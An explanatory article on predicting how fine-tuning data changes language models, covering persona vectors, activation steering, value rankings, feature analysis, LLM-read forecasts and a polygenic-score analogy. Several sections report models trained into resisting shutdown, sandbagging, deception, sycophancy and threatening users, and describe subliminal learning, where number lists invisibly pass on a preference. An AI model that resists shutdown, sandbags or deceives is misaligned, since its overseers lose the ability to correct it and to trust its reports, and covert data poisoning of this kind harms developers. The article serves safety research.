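Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are trait directions of the kind that Concept Influence uses. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to extract one for altruism from Qwen2.5-7B:

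1. Collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one written to be altruistic and one written not to be.
2. Have another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Keep the pairs in which the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores less than 50.
3. Run the model on the remaining answers and average its activations at a chosen layer over all the words of each answer.
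4. In each pair, subtract the second average from the first. The persona vector is the mean of these differences.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, the developer measures how far its answers lie along this vector compared with the answers the base model would have given. Let *v* be the persona vector, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> a prompt in the dataset, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> its training answer and *y*′<sub>*i*</sub> the base model's own answer. If *a* stands for the average activations over an answer, then

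projection difference = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sup>T</sup>[*a*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *a*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*′<sub>*i*</sub>)]

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers and *v* were (0.6, 0.8). If a training answer is at (3, 2) and the model's own answer is at (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1), so the training answer contributes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the model's own answer were also at (3, 2), the contribution would be zero. An alarming training answer therefore adds nothing to the forecast if the model already writes answers like it.

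Like a polygenic score, the projection difference adds up small contributions, each of which is the same whatever else is in the dataset. Geneticists estimate each variant's effect from people whose trait they have measured, but the projection difference uses no data from fine-tuned models. The result is in units of activation, so a developer can't read it as a percentage of sycophantic answers.

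Kowal and colleagues show that the formula is a rough version of their influence calculation. They first drop the Hessian, as gradient similarity does. Then they assume that a push on the activations for a training text carries over unchanged to the activations for a test question. Finally, they replace the gradient with the difference between the training answer and the model's own answer. The second simplification assumes, without calculating, how training on one kind of text affects answers to another. This may be why projection differences were less reliable than gradient methods on the dataset of mathematical mistakes. But projection differences took only 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about an eighth of the time for influence functions, and the slowest part was generating the model's own answers.

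The best-known result about persona vectors comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues, who measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations along a persona vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong correlation between this shift and the trait the model expressed. Both measurements come from the trained model, so the correlation is useful for monitoring training. It is not evidence that the data alone predicts the trait, so it doesn't show how well the projection difference predicts the trained model's trait score.

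Runjin Chen and colleagues made forecasts by comparing the projections of different datasets onto the same vector. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, points out that predicting a new dataset's effect this way requires first fine-tuning the same model on known datasets, to measure how strongly the trait appears at a given projection.

The method also assumes that a direction found in the base model still controls the trait after training, and there is good evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early versions of OLMo 3 and found that they still steered the finished assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations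 throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the extracted directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

### A test with false facts

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors could identify which of several datasets would do the most harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Among the models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the most extreme.

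Within each subject, projections of the training data onto the base model's persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the wrongness of the answers. Of the eight traits measured, these three also shifted most after training, so the projections were a useful warning. The probability that the base model assigned to the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test was a simpler predictor. The lower it was, the more misaligned the model became after training on those answers, with correlations above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions. Each correlation is based on only a handful of datasets.

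A second experiment kept the false claims the same and varied how the data presented them. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose true outcomes the base model strongly favoured, and created two datasets that asserted the same false outcome for each event. For one dataset, a system prompt told the model writing the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, the prompt described a coherent world in which that outcome was true. The researchers removed both prompts before fine-tuning.

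The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but the two versions had similar projections on all eight persona vectors. Both scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The projections reflected the falsehood common to both versions, but not the difference that made the instructed version cause more misalignment.

The harm did correlate with how strongly the model still represented the true outcome after training. Among the instructed datasets, the strength of this representation had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. A developer can measure it only after training the model.

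### Adding the dataset's average to the model

Another way to make a forecast is to imitate the effect of training and observe what the model does. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting unintended behaviour from a dataset Data2Behavior. Their method starts by running the base model on every training example and averaging the activations at the last token, which is the last word or part of a word. For layer *l*,

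*h*<sup>(*l*)</sup> = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup>

where *h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> is the hidden state, another name for the activations, at the end of example *i*. The base model then answers test questions while the researchers add this average to its activations at every layer:

new activations = *a*<sup>(*l*)</sup> + α × *h*<sup>(*l*)</sup>

The scaling coefficient α sets the strength of the addition. The forecast is the share of the resulting answers that show the behaviour. Unlike a projection, this share is directly comparable with the trained model's rate.

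Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets that look harmless. One consisted of number lists continued by a model that had been instructed to love pandas. The continuations never mentioned pandas, but training another model on them made it more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning. Similar datasets promoted the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and New York City. Keyword searches found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when asked to read the examples, even with an explanation of subliminal learning.

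The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the favoured animal, place or leader.

| Preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was a rise of 12.6 points, but the actual rise was 89. For New York, the forecast was a rise of 7 points, but the actual change was a fall of 72.

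The New York result is partly a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Training the same model on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, reduced its preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. Relative to that baseline, the biased dataset raised the preference slightly. The method may have detected a real signal in the data but missed the much larger drop that almost any training would have caused.

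The forecast also depends on the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which in practice meant the one where the behaviour was most visible while the answers remained coherent. Setting α to zero leaves the base model unchanged, so the highest rate in this range can't be lower than the rate before training. Forecasts made this way will therefore almost never show a fall.

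The method also can't forecast a very large rise if the model breaks down first. In a separate test with the Reagan data, the predicted rate was between 15% and 19% when α was 1 and between 17% and 22% when α was 2. When α was 3, the model began to produce nonsense and the rate dropped, and no setting came near 98%. The method also underpredicted the panda rate for another model, Qwen2.5-32B, at 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

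The method predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts. The rate was 40.75% before training. Training on each of four datasets raised it, and the method predicted all four increases. But it predicted larger increases for the two datasets of harmless instructions than for the two code datasets, when the code datasets actually raised the rate more. It ranked the datasets correctly within each pair.

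Data2Behavior forecasts took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. In the Reagan case, four of the 8,747 examples were enough to predict a rise. This was an easy case because every example came from a model given the same instruction. Wang and colleagues expect mixed datasets to be harder.

### Ranking a model's values

The MATS study forecasts changes in 265 values at once, rather than in a single trait. A value here is a consideration, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that affects how a model answers subjective questions.

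The study measured these values with 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other. For each question, Claude Opus 4 had written example answers that ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A language model used the examples to score the tested model's answer from 0 to 6 on both values, and the value with the higher score won. The Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rate chess players, turned these wins into a score *s* for each value:

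probability that value *i* beats value *j* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

If one value scores a point higher than another, it wins about 73% of the time. Comparing the scores before and after a stage of training shows which values rose or fell. In OLMo 3, values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. Reinforcement learning barely changed the ranking.

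The researchers compared three ways of forecasting these changes from the data and the model as it stood before training:

- **Activations.** For supervised fine-tuning, they subtracted the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training answer, as in the projection difference. For preference training, they compared the preferred answer with the rejected one, as Goodfire did with its probe.
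- **Gradients.** They calculated how the activations would have to change to reduce the training loss on each example.
- **Text embeddings.** A separate OpenAI model converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This method makes no use of the model being trained.

The researchers also derived a vector for each value from the example answers in the test. The forecast for each value was the dataset's average projection onto that value's vector. They ranked the values by projection and compared this ranking with the ranking of the actual changes. They did not interpret the size or sign of any single projection, because a value vector may contain a general component that almost every dataset shares.

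Most of the correlations were positive. Activations were the most consistent method and worked better than text embeddings for preference training, while embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. Embeddings did well on broad datasets, where the values are visible in the text, but failed on a narrow dataset of buggy code that weakened some of the model's safety-related values. An embedding of that dataset represents only ordinary programming questions. The model's own activations gave a moderate correlation on the same dataset, which suggests the forecast depends on what the model already associates with bad code.

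Using 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same forecasts as using all of it, so the relevant signal was probably spread throughout the data. Another experiment supports using averages. Fine-tuning OLMo on only the safer half of a collection of real conversations made it safer than fine-tuning it on the whole collection, even with fewer examples.

The researchers nevertheless call their results "somewhat inconclusive", and suspect that their approximations were too simple. The forecasts failed for two of OLMo's own supervised stages. Long training, or training that starts from a model that isn't yet an assistant, may change the model so much that its original answers are no longer a useful reference point. Some of the success elsewhere may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, which shifts many values together. A ranking also doesn't show how large the changes will be, so it gave no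 indication that Llama models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice would become openly misaligned.

### Features that separate preferred from rejected answers

A developer using any of these methods has to specify the traits or values to look for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, instead identifies candidates from the data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as religious texts or refusals.

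They applied this to Dolci, the dataset used to fine-tune OLMo 3, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. Once the model had been through supervised fine-tuning, they ran it on each preference pair and recorded which features were active in the preferred and rejected answers. They then grouped related features and made two kinds of forecast.

One kind starts from a group of features in the answers and looks for parts of the dataset where the preferred answers contain it unusually often. To avoid circular reasoning, Bhalla and colleagues first sorted the pairs by topic without using the information about which answer was preferred. They then calculated, for each topic,

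signal = (average preferred-minus-rejected difference within the topic) − (average difference in the other pairs)

The subtraction matters because preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

The other kind of forecast starts from the prompts. For example, it may indicate that when users ask speculative questions about physics, the preferred answers flatter them more than the rejected ones do. This can reveal behaviour that an average over the whole dataset would hide.

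To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues carried out the preference training and compared the features in the model's answers before and after. The forecasts that started from the answers had an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.58 for those that started from the prompts. The lower R² is unsurprising because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The forecasts also led to predictions about behaviour. They identified the pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and Llama, like OLMo, became less safe after preference training. Llama also became more sycophantic about physics, better at recognising benchmark questions and more likely to invent links to sensitive resources. Bhalla and colleagues picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases show that the method can find real problems but not how often its warnings are right.

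The R² of 0.9 that Bhalla and colleagues report isn't comparable to the figure for the best polygenic scores for height, which is half as large. Polygenic scores explain differences between people, whereas Bhalla and colleagues explained differences between groups of features within one training run, using test prompts from the training dataset. Their result is strong evidence about which features a given dataset will strengthen most, but much weaker evidence about which of two datasets will make a model more sycophantic, which is closer to the question in the forecasting benchmark of Chen and colleagues.

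### Direction, rank and size

Activation forecasts often get the direction of a change right, and they can often rank traits by how much a dataset will strengthen them. They are worse at comparing datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, used gradients to calculate how far the first step of training on a dataset would shift the model towards misaligned answers on each group of test prompts. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over 375 steps.

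Most of that correlation came from the fact that some prompts are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The first step on insecure code pointed slightly further towards misalignment than the first step on the same code presented as educational. But a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the finished insecure-code models' answers as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models. A first step on harmless conversations pointed further towards misalignment than a first step on either version of the code, so a developer screening datasets with this measure would have rejected the harmless conversations first.

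Forecasts can also get the direction of a change wrong when they don't fully account for how the starting model behaves. In the MATS study, one preference dataset paired unsafe answers with even less safe ones. Because the preferred answers were the safer of the two, the forecast was that OLMo would become safer. It became less safe, because even the preferred answers were far less safe than what OLMo would have written. A forecast that included OLMo's own answers could have predicted this.

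The size of a change is the hardest part to predict. The MATS researchers trained OLMo on preference pairs, and another copy on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Swapping reverses the sign of every projection but keeps its magnitude, so a forecast based on projections alone would give equal and opposite changes. But the swapped pairs, which pushed the model towards refusing more, changed its values considerably more than the original pairs did. OLMo had already learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, and strengthening that tendency was easier than undoing it.

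The formulas also leave out the length of training and the size of each update, which both affect how much a model changes. A developer can account for them by fine-tuning the same model on several known datasets, using the training settings planned for the new dataset, and fitting a line that relates projection to measured behaviour. But each calibration dataset requires its own training run, so forecasting saves less computation.

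## Forecasts made by reading the dataset

A developer who fine-tunes a proprietary model through its maker's API can't see the model's activations, so they can't use the methods in the previous section. They can still read the dataset, or have a language model read it, and predict what training on it will do. Two large studies from the autumn of 2026 tested such predictions, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions in one study and scored 86% in the other.

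### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether a particular failure will emerge after a particular model is trained on a particular dataset. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy, refusing harmless requests and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

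The datasets come from three sources:

- Ten datasets each show one failure in one subject. In the finance dataset, for example, the assistant predicts exact price movements without admitting any uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept those that showed the failure but that a safety reviewer would probably not flag.
- Six datasets contain accurate answers to questions about subjects such as astronomy and law. They show what harmless fine-tuning does.
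- Sixteen datasets consist of real training conversations from Dolci and UltraChat, two public collections. In most of them, flawed examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows.

Each failure has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of which is misaligned. In one sycophancy question, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the user's instinct. A model's rate is the share of its answers that are misaligned.

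A failure counts as emerged if the increase in this rate passes two tests. The first is for statistical significance. It compares the model's answers to each question before and after training, and requires p < 0.05. With 200 questions, an average increase of half a percentage point can be enough, so there is also a minimum size:

minimum increase = μ + *K* × σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets caused in the same model and failure mode. Chen and colleagues set *K* separately for each model, so that harmless training passes the size test at most about 5% of the time. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy rate by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and *K* is 2. The minimum is then 1 percentage point, so a rise from 3% to 3.8% doesn't count.

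The minimum is close to zero for models that harmless training hardly changes, so 15% of the failures that emerged outside the harmless datasets were increases of less than one percentage point. A correct forecast of emergence therefore does not always predict a serious problem.

For the final test, Chen and colleagues set aside nine datasets and the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every test question paired one of these models with one of these datasets. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants a forecast for a newer model and new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions (22%).

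### Prompted models and self-forecasts

Chen and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well forecasters ranked the questions. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Seventeen leading models tried to predict whether a failure would emerge after fine-tuning. Each was given 100 rows of the dataset, a description of the failure with ten sample questions, the target model's failure rate before training, and the rule for deciding whether the failure had emerged. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%. Showing two of the models more than 100 rows did not improve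 their forecasts.

When the target models forecast their own behaviour, their AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This gave no sign that they had private knowledge of how training would change them. Chen and colleagues point out that the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may be worse at forecasting in general.

Other work also gives little support to the idea that models have private knowledge of themselves. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) had models predict whether training them on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They were right 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 was right 64% of the time when predicting the behaviour of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what a model says about its own behaviour predicts other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. A model's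 answers about itself are therefore mostly information about AI assistants in general.

Results from other models were more useful. Chen and colleagues gave three leading forecasters a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. This raised their AUROCs from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table. A developer with a new dataset would have to train at least one small model to get this information.

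Practice on the task helped too. Inkling, a model with downloadable weights, improved from 0.553 to 0.682 after fine-tuning on questions with known outcomes.

### Four signals and a regression

The best forecaster in the study uses language models to read the data but leaves the final probability to a logistic regression. The regression combines four signals, all available before the target model is trained:

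- The base rate, α, is how often the failure emerged in the training runs used to build the forecaster.
- Coherence, γ, measures how consistently and deliberately the dataset pushes a model towards this particular failure. A GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any problematic patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows and gives a score from 0 to 100. The signal is the average of five such scores.
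- Breadth, *B*, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes.
- The starting rate, *b*, is how often the target model picks the misaligned option before training.

In its report on a dataset of business advice, the agent estimated that 98% to 100% of the answers agreed with the user's premise. It also noted that the assistant endorsed opposite positions when users worded their questions differently, a pattern that a reader can find only by comparing rows.

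With each signal expressed in standard deviations from its average, the regression is

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40*B* − 0.50γ − 0.19*b*

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−log-odds</sup>)

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. Breadth and coherence nearly always rise together. If both are one standard deviation above average, the log-odds rise to −0.07 and the forecast becomes 48%.

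This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on the test questions, but its forecast for any single dataset a developer wants to screen would still be very uncertain. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not), was 0.134, where lower is better. Forecasting 22% for every question would score 0.173, so the forecaster reduced the squared error by a little under a quarter, an R² of about 0.23.

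Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases by risk almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were badly off, with a Brier score of 0.206, which is worse than forecasting 22% every time.

Chen and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.03 for the AUROC, which understates the uncertainty because it treats the 426 questions as independent. The questions come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

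### Why breadth has the largest weight

Breadth has the largest weight because, in emergent misalignment, a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several. Breadth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. Knowing that the finance dataset strongly encourages some kind of misbehaviour is more useful for forecasting whether it will make a model deceptive than knowing its deception score.

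The weight on breadth exaggerates how much breadth adds, because breadth and coherence have a correlation of 0.97. The regression can shift weight between them with almost no effect on the forecasts. This overlap also explains why coherence has a negative weight, which doesn't mean that a coherent push towards a failure makes the failure less likely. Chen and colleagues also refitted the regression with signals removed. They left out the validation data this time, so the version with all the signals scored 0.797.

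| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 |
| Without coherence | 0.802 |
| Without breadth | 0.809 |
| Without coherence and breadth | 0.736 |
| Without the base rate | 0.655 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 |

Only the base rate is indispensable. On its own it beats every prompted model, although it contains no information about the dataset. It works because some failures appear after many kinds of training and others rarely do. The base rate can't help a developer choose between two datasets, because the rate for a given failure, such as deception, is the same for both. Among questions about the same failure, the base rate alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

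Reading the data helps predict which datasets will produce a given failure. Among questions about the same failure, all four signals together scored 0.79, while the base rate and starting rate alone scored 0.70. Those two signals can distinguish between models but not between datasets. When the dataset was fixed and the question was which failures would emerge in which models, reading the data did not improve on those two signals.

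### How much depends on the dataset

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in emergence each factor could explain, using the 2,336 questions on which they fitted the regression.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 8% |
| Dataset | 33% |
| Model | 19% |
| Combination of model and dataset, and noise | 40% |

The shares for failure mode, dataset and model are upper limits because the researchers calculated the averages from the same outcomes they were explaining. The remaining share is an upper limit on the effect of combining a particular model with a particular dataset, because it also includes labeling errors.

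A forecaster given the average effect of every dataset on every failure, but no information about the target model, could explain at most 41% of this variation. The four-signal forecaster uses little more information about the model, since only the starting rate depends on it. The starting rate has a small weight, which is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for many questions sharing a dataset. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

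The study used only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples, so the results may also not hold for preference training, reinforcement learning or datasets of ordinary commercial size. The researchers resampled the models' answers and found that only about 2% of the labels would change, but this doesn't show whether another training run on the same data would give the same labels. The labels also come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad option from a list may not write a bad answer of its own.

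### Removing the rows behind a forecast

If a forecast predicts bad behaviour, the developer will want to know which rows to remove. Chen and colleagues had a language model read each row along with the forecast and the reasons for it, and drop the rows that showed the predicted behaviour. They then made a new forecast and repeated the process until no failure had a higher predicted probability than it would for harmless data.

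They first tried this classifier on a mixture in which a quarter of the rows were sandbagged answers about coding. It found 2% of those rows without the forecast and 21% with it. Part of the difference came from the wording of the prompt, since the classifier found 9% without the forecast when given a more neutral prompt. These rows are hard to find because a single sandbagged answer looks much like an ordinary mediocre one.

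They then filtered 1,000 real conversations from UltraChat, removing 244 rows, and compared the result with removing 244 rows at random. The table shows how much training raised the rate of misaligned choices, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-guided filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
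| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-guided filtering clearly helped Qwen. For GPT-4.1 it did worse than random removal, and the researchers have not tested an explanation for this. The effects are small because the original conversations caused little misalignment. When sycophantic advice made up 10% of the data, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

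It is unclear whether filtering helps in open-ended conversations. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model talks to the target for up to 30 turns and another rates the target's behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most concerning. The average rating was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, and the difference between the last two was indistinguishable from zero. Filtering gave no advantage in conversations of up to 10 turns.

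Engels and Nanda's filters also often failed. They suggest one possible reason, which is that some examples teach a trait even though they show it too mildly for a filter to detect.

### Datasets chosen to surprise their readers

An attentive reader can find the failures in Chen and colleagues' flawed datasets. Ye and colleagues instead looked for datasets whose effects readers would miss. Their automated search produced 6,575 datasets that look fairly ordinary, most with about 150 prompts and answers. Fine-tuning on each one makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show one of eight target behaviours more often. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving, talking like someone from the nineteenth century and recommending academic careers.

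In one example, the data consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the trained model apologizes repeatedly when criticized. The increases in such behavior are often modest, and some disappear when the researchers train on the same data again.

Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read every dataset and chose from a list of the eight behaviours. All three missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets. In a harder test, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four possible side effects without seeing any options. One of its guesses fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets, and none matched even weakly for another 19%. The largest version of GPT-5.6 was not consistently the most accurate, so a more capable reader may not be enough to prevent these misses.

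The side effects also appeared in models other than the small one used in the search. Ye and colleagues trained five other Llama and Qwen models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The share ranged from 55% for drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona. Surprising datasets transferred less often. Of the datasets that the GPT-5.6 readers identified correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those that all three readers missed.

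Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which would make forecasting from the data alone a reasonable goal. The 72% figure may overstate this, because the researchers later found that ordinary fine-tuning data can raise some behaviours significantly above the untrained model's rate. Chen and colleagues guard against this problem by requiring a minimum increase. A dataset can also raise a behaviour in every model but much more in some than in others, so the particular combination of model and dataset can have a large effect even when transfer between models is common.

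### Researchers against a language model

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets from the collection and choose which of the eight listed behaviours each one causes. Four failed an attention check and were excluded. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, which ranged from easy to hard for the GPT-5.6 readers. The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction.

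After the study, the researchers found that each of the 64 datasets causes at least one behaviour besides its target. They therefore counted a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset causes, and also reported the results under the original rule.

| What counts as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
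| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The participants did only slightly better than guessing under either rule, but their accuracy rose with their stated confidence. They scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three GPT-5.6 readers had identified and 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed.

Much of the language model's 86% came from one repeated answer, "resisting shutdown". GPT-5.6 Sol made three predictions for each of the 64 datasets, and 110 of the 192 predictions named the target. Of the other 82, 64 were "resisting shutdown". Training on any one of 43 datasets makes the model resist shutdown more, whatever the target, so 44 of those 64 answers counted as correct. Only 12 other answers gained credit from the more generous rule.

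Someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time, without reading any of the datasets, would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. Ye and colleagues suspect that the behaviour is so common because, before fine-tuning, the model often answers questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and almost any of these datasets makes it more willing to engage. The 57% score for the target behaviour is therefore better evidence that the model learned something from reading the data.

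Ye and colleagues found a similar result in a larger check of 540 datasets, taken from an extended collection with 18 behaviours and a stricter rule for what counts as an effect. Among the datasets that caused their target behaviour again after retraining, 96% also caused at least one other. When the GPT-5.6 readers missed the target, 28% of their answers named another behaviour that the dataset caused. But most of those answers named resisting shutdown or endorsing a user's delusions, the two most common side effects. When those two received no credit, the share was 9%, slightly below the 12% expected from random wrong answers.

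### Why the two studies give different scores

GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, so the gap in its results must come mostly from the tests, which differ most in the question the model had to answer. Ye and colleagues told it that the dataset causes one of eight behaviours and asked it only to choose which. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, it had to judge whether a given failure would increase enough in a given model to exceed a threshold it didn't know. It is easy to see that unhedged price predictions are more likely to teach overconfidence than excessive refusal, but much harder to tell whether they will noticeably change GPT-4.1.

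The datasets also differ. Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that had already changed a model's behaviour, then chose an even spread from easy to hard for their human study. A different spread would have given different accuracies. Chen and colleagues' test set includes harmless answers about health and unaltered conversations, for which the right forecast is usually that nothing will emerge.

Base rates determine how well a forecaster can score without any insight into the data. Chen and colleagues also report results on a balanced version of their test, because answering "no" to every question in the original would be right 78% of the time. The definition of a positive case is partly a matter of choice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that common measures of misalignment can count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour.

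Therefore, neither 0.65 nor 86% measures in general how well language models can forecast the effects of training data. A developer with a new dataset has no list of eight possible effects, one of which is certain to occur. The developer also does not know what share of the datasets they are considering is harmful, and that share could be far below the benchmark's 22% of positive cases.

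## Why a strong association can give a weak forecast for one case

The accuracy figures in the previous sections summarise many cases. A developer about to train on a dataset needs a forecast for that one case, and a high average accuracy can be a poor guide to it. Doctors and patients have the same problem when they apply polygenic scores to one person.

### One person's height

Height suits polygenic scores well because it is highly heritable and easy to measure. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 variants associated with height. Together these variants explained 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry.

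Suppose the standard deviation of height among people of the same sex is 7 centimetres. The score leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, so

remaining standard deviation = 7 × √(1 − 0.40) = 5.4 centimetres

If the remaining differences follow a normal curve, 95% of people are within 1.96 of these standard deviations, or 10.6 centimetres, of their predicted height. A man with a predicted height of 178 centimetres could easily be 168 or 188. Without the score, the range would be plus or minus 13.7 centimetres, so explaining 40% of the variance narrows it by less than a quarter. A score would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve the range.

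Larger studies of the same kind won't help much. When Yengo and colleagues used every variant in their reference panel, the share rose only to 45%, which gives a range of plus or minus 10.2 centimetres. The 12,111 variants already account for nearly all the heritability from common variants.

The same score predicts the average height of a group much more precisely than the height of one person. Among 100 unrelated people with the same score, most individual deviations cancel out, so the 95% range for their average is about plus or minus 1.1 centimetres.

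A very low p-value doesn't show that a score can accurately predict one person's height. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* tested an earlier height score on 158,951 people and reported a p-value below 10<sup>−128</sup>, which leaves no doubt that the score is associated with height. But the score explained only 31.6% of the variance, so people with the same score still varied widely in height. A larger study would tend to give a smaller p-value without reducing that variation.

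### Odds ratios and detection rates

For diseases, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who get the disease divided by the number who don't, so a risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The odds ratio per standard deviation is the factor by which the odds rise when the score rises by one standard deviation.

To see what this means for screening, suppose the scores of people who will get the disease and people who won't follow two normal curves. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are a distance *d* apart. At a score of *x*, the ratio of the two curves' heights is *e*<sup>*dx* − *d*²/2</sup>. Raising *x* by 1 multiplies this ratio, and therefore the odds, by *e*<sup>*d*</sup>:

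odds ratio per standard deviation = *e*<sup>*d*</sup>

An odds ratio of 1.65 therefore means that the curves are only half a standard deviation apart. Now suppose a clinic sets its threshold so that 5% of the people who will stay healthy test positive. That threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, and

detection rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 − *d*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. With *d* = 0.5, the detection rate is about 13%. Each standard deviation raises the odds by two thirds, and the test still misses 87% of the people who will get the disease.

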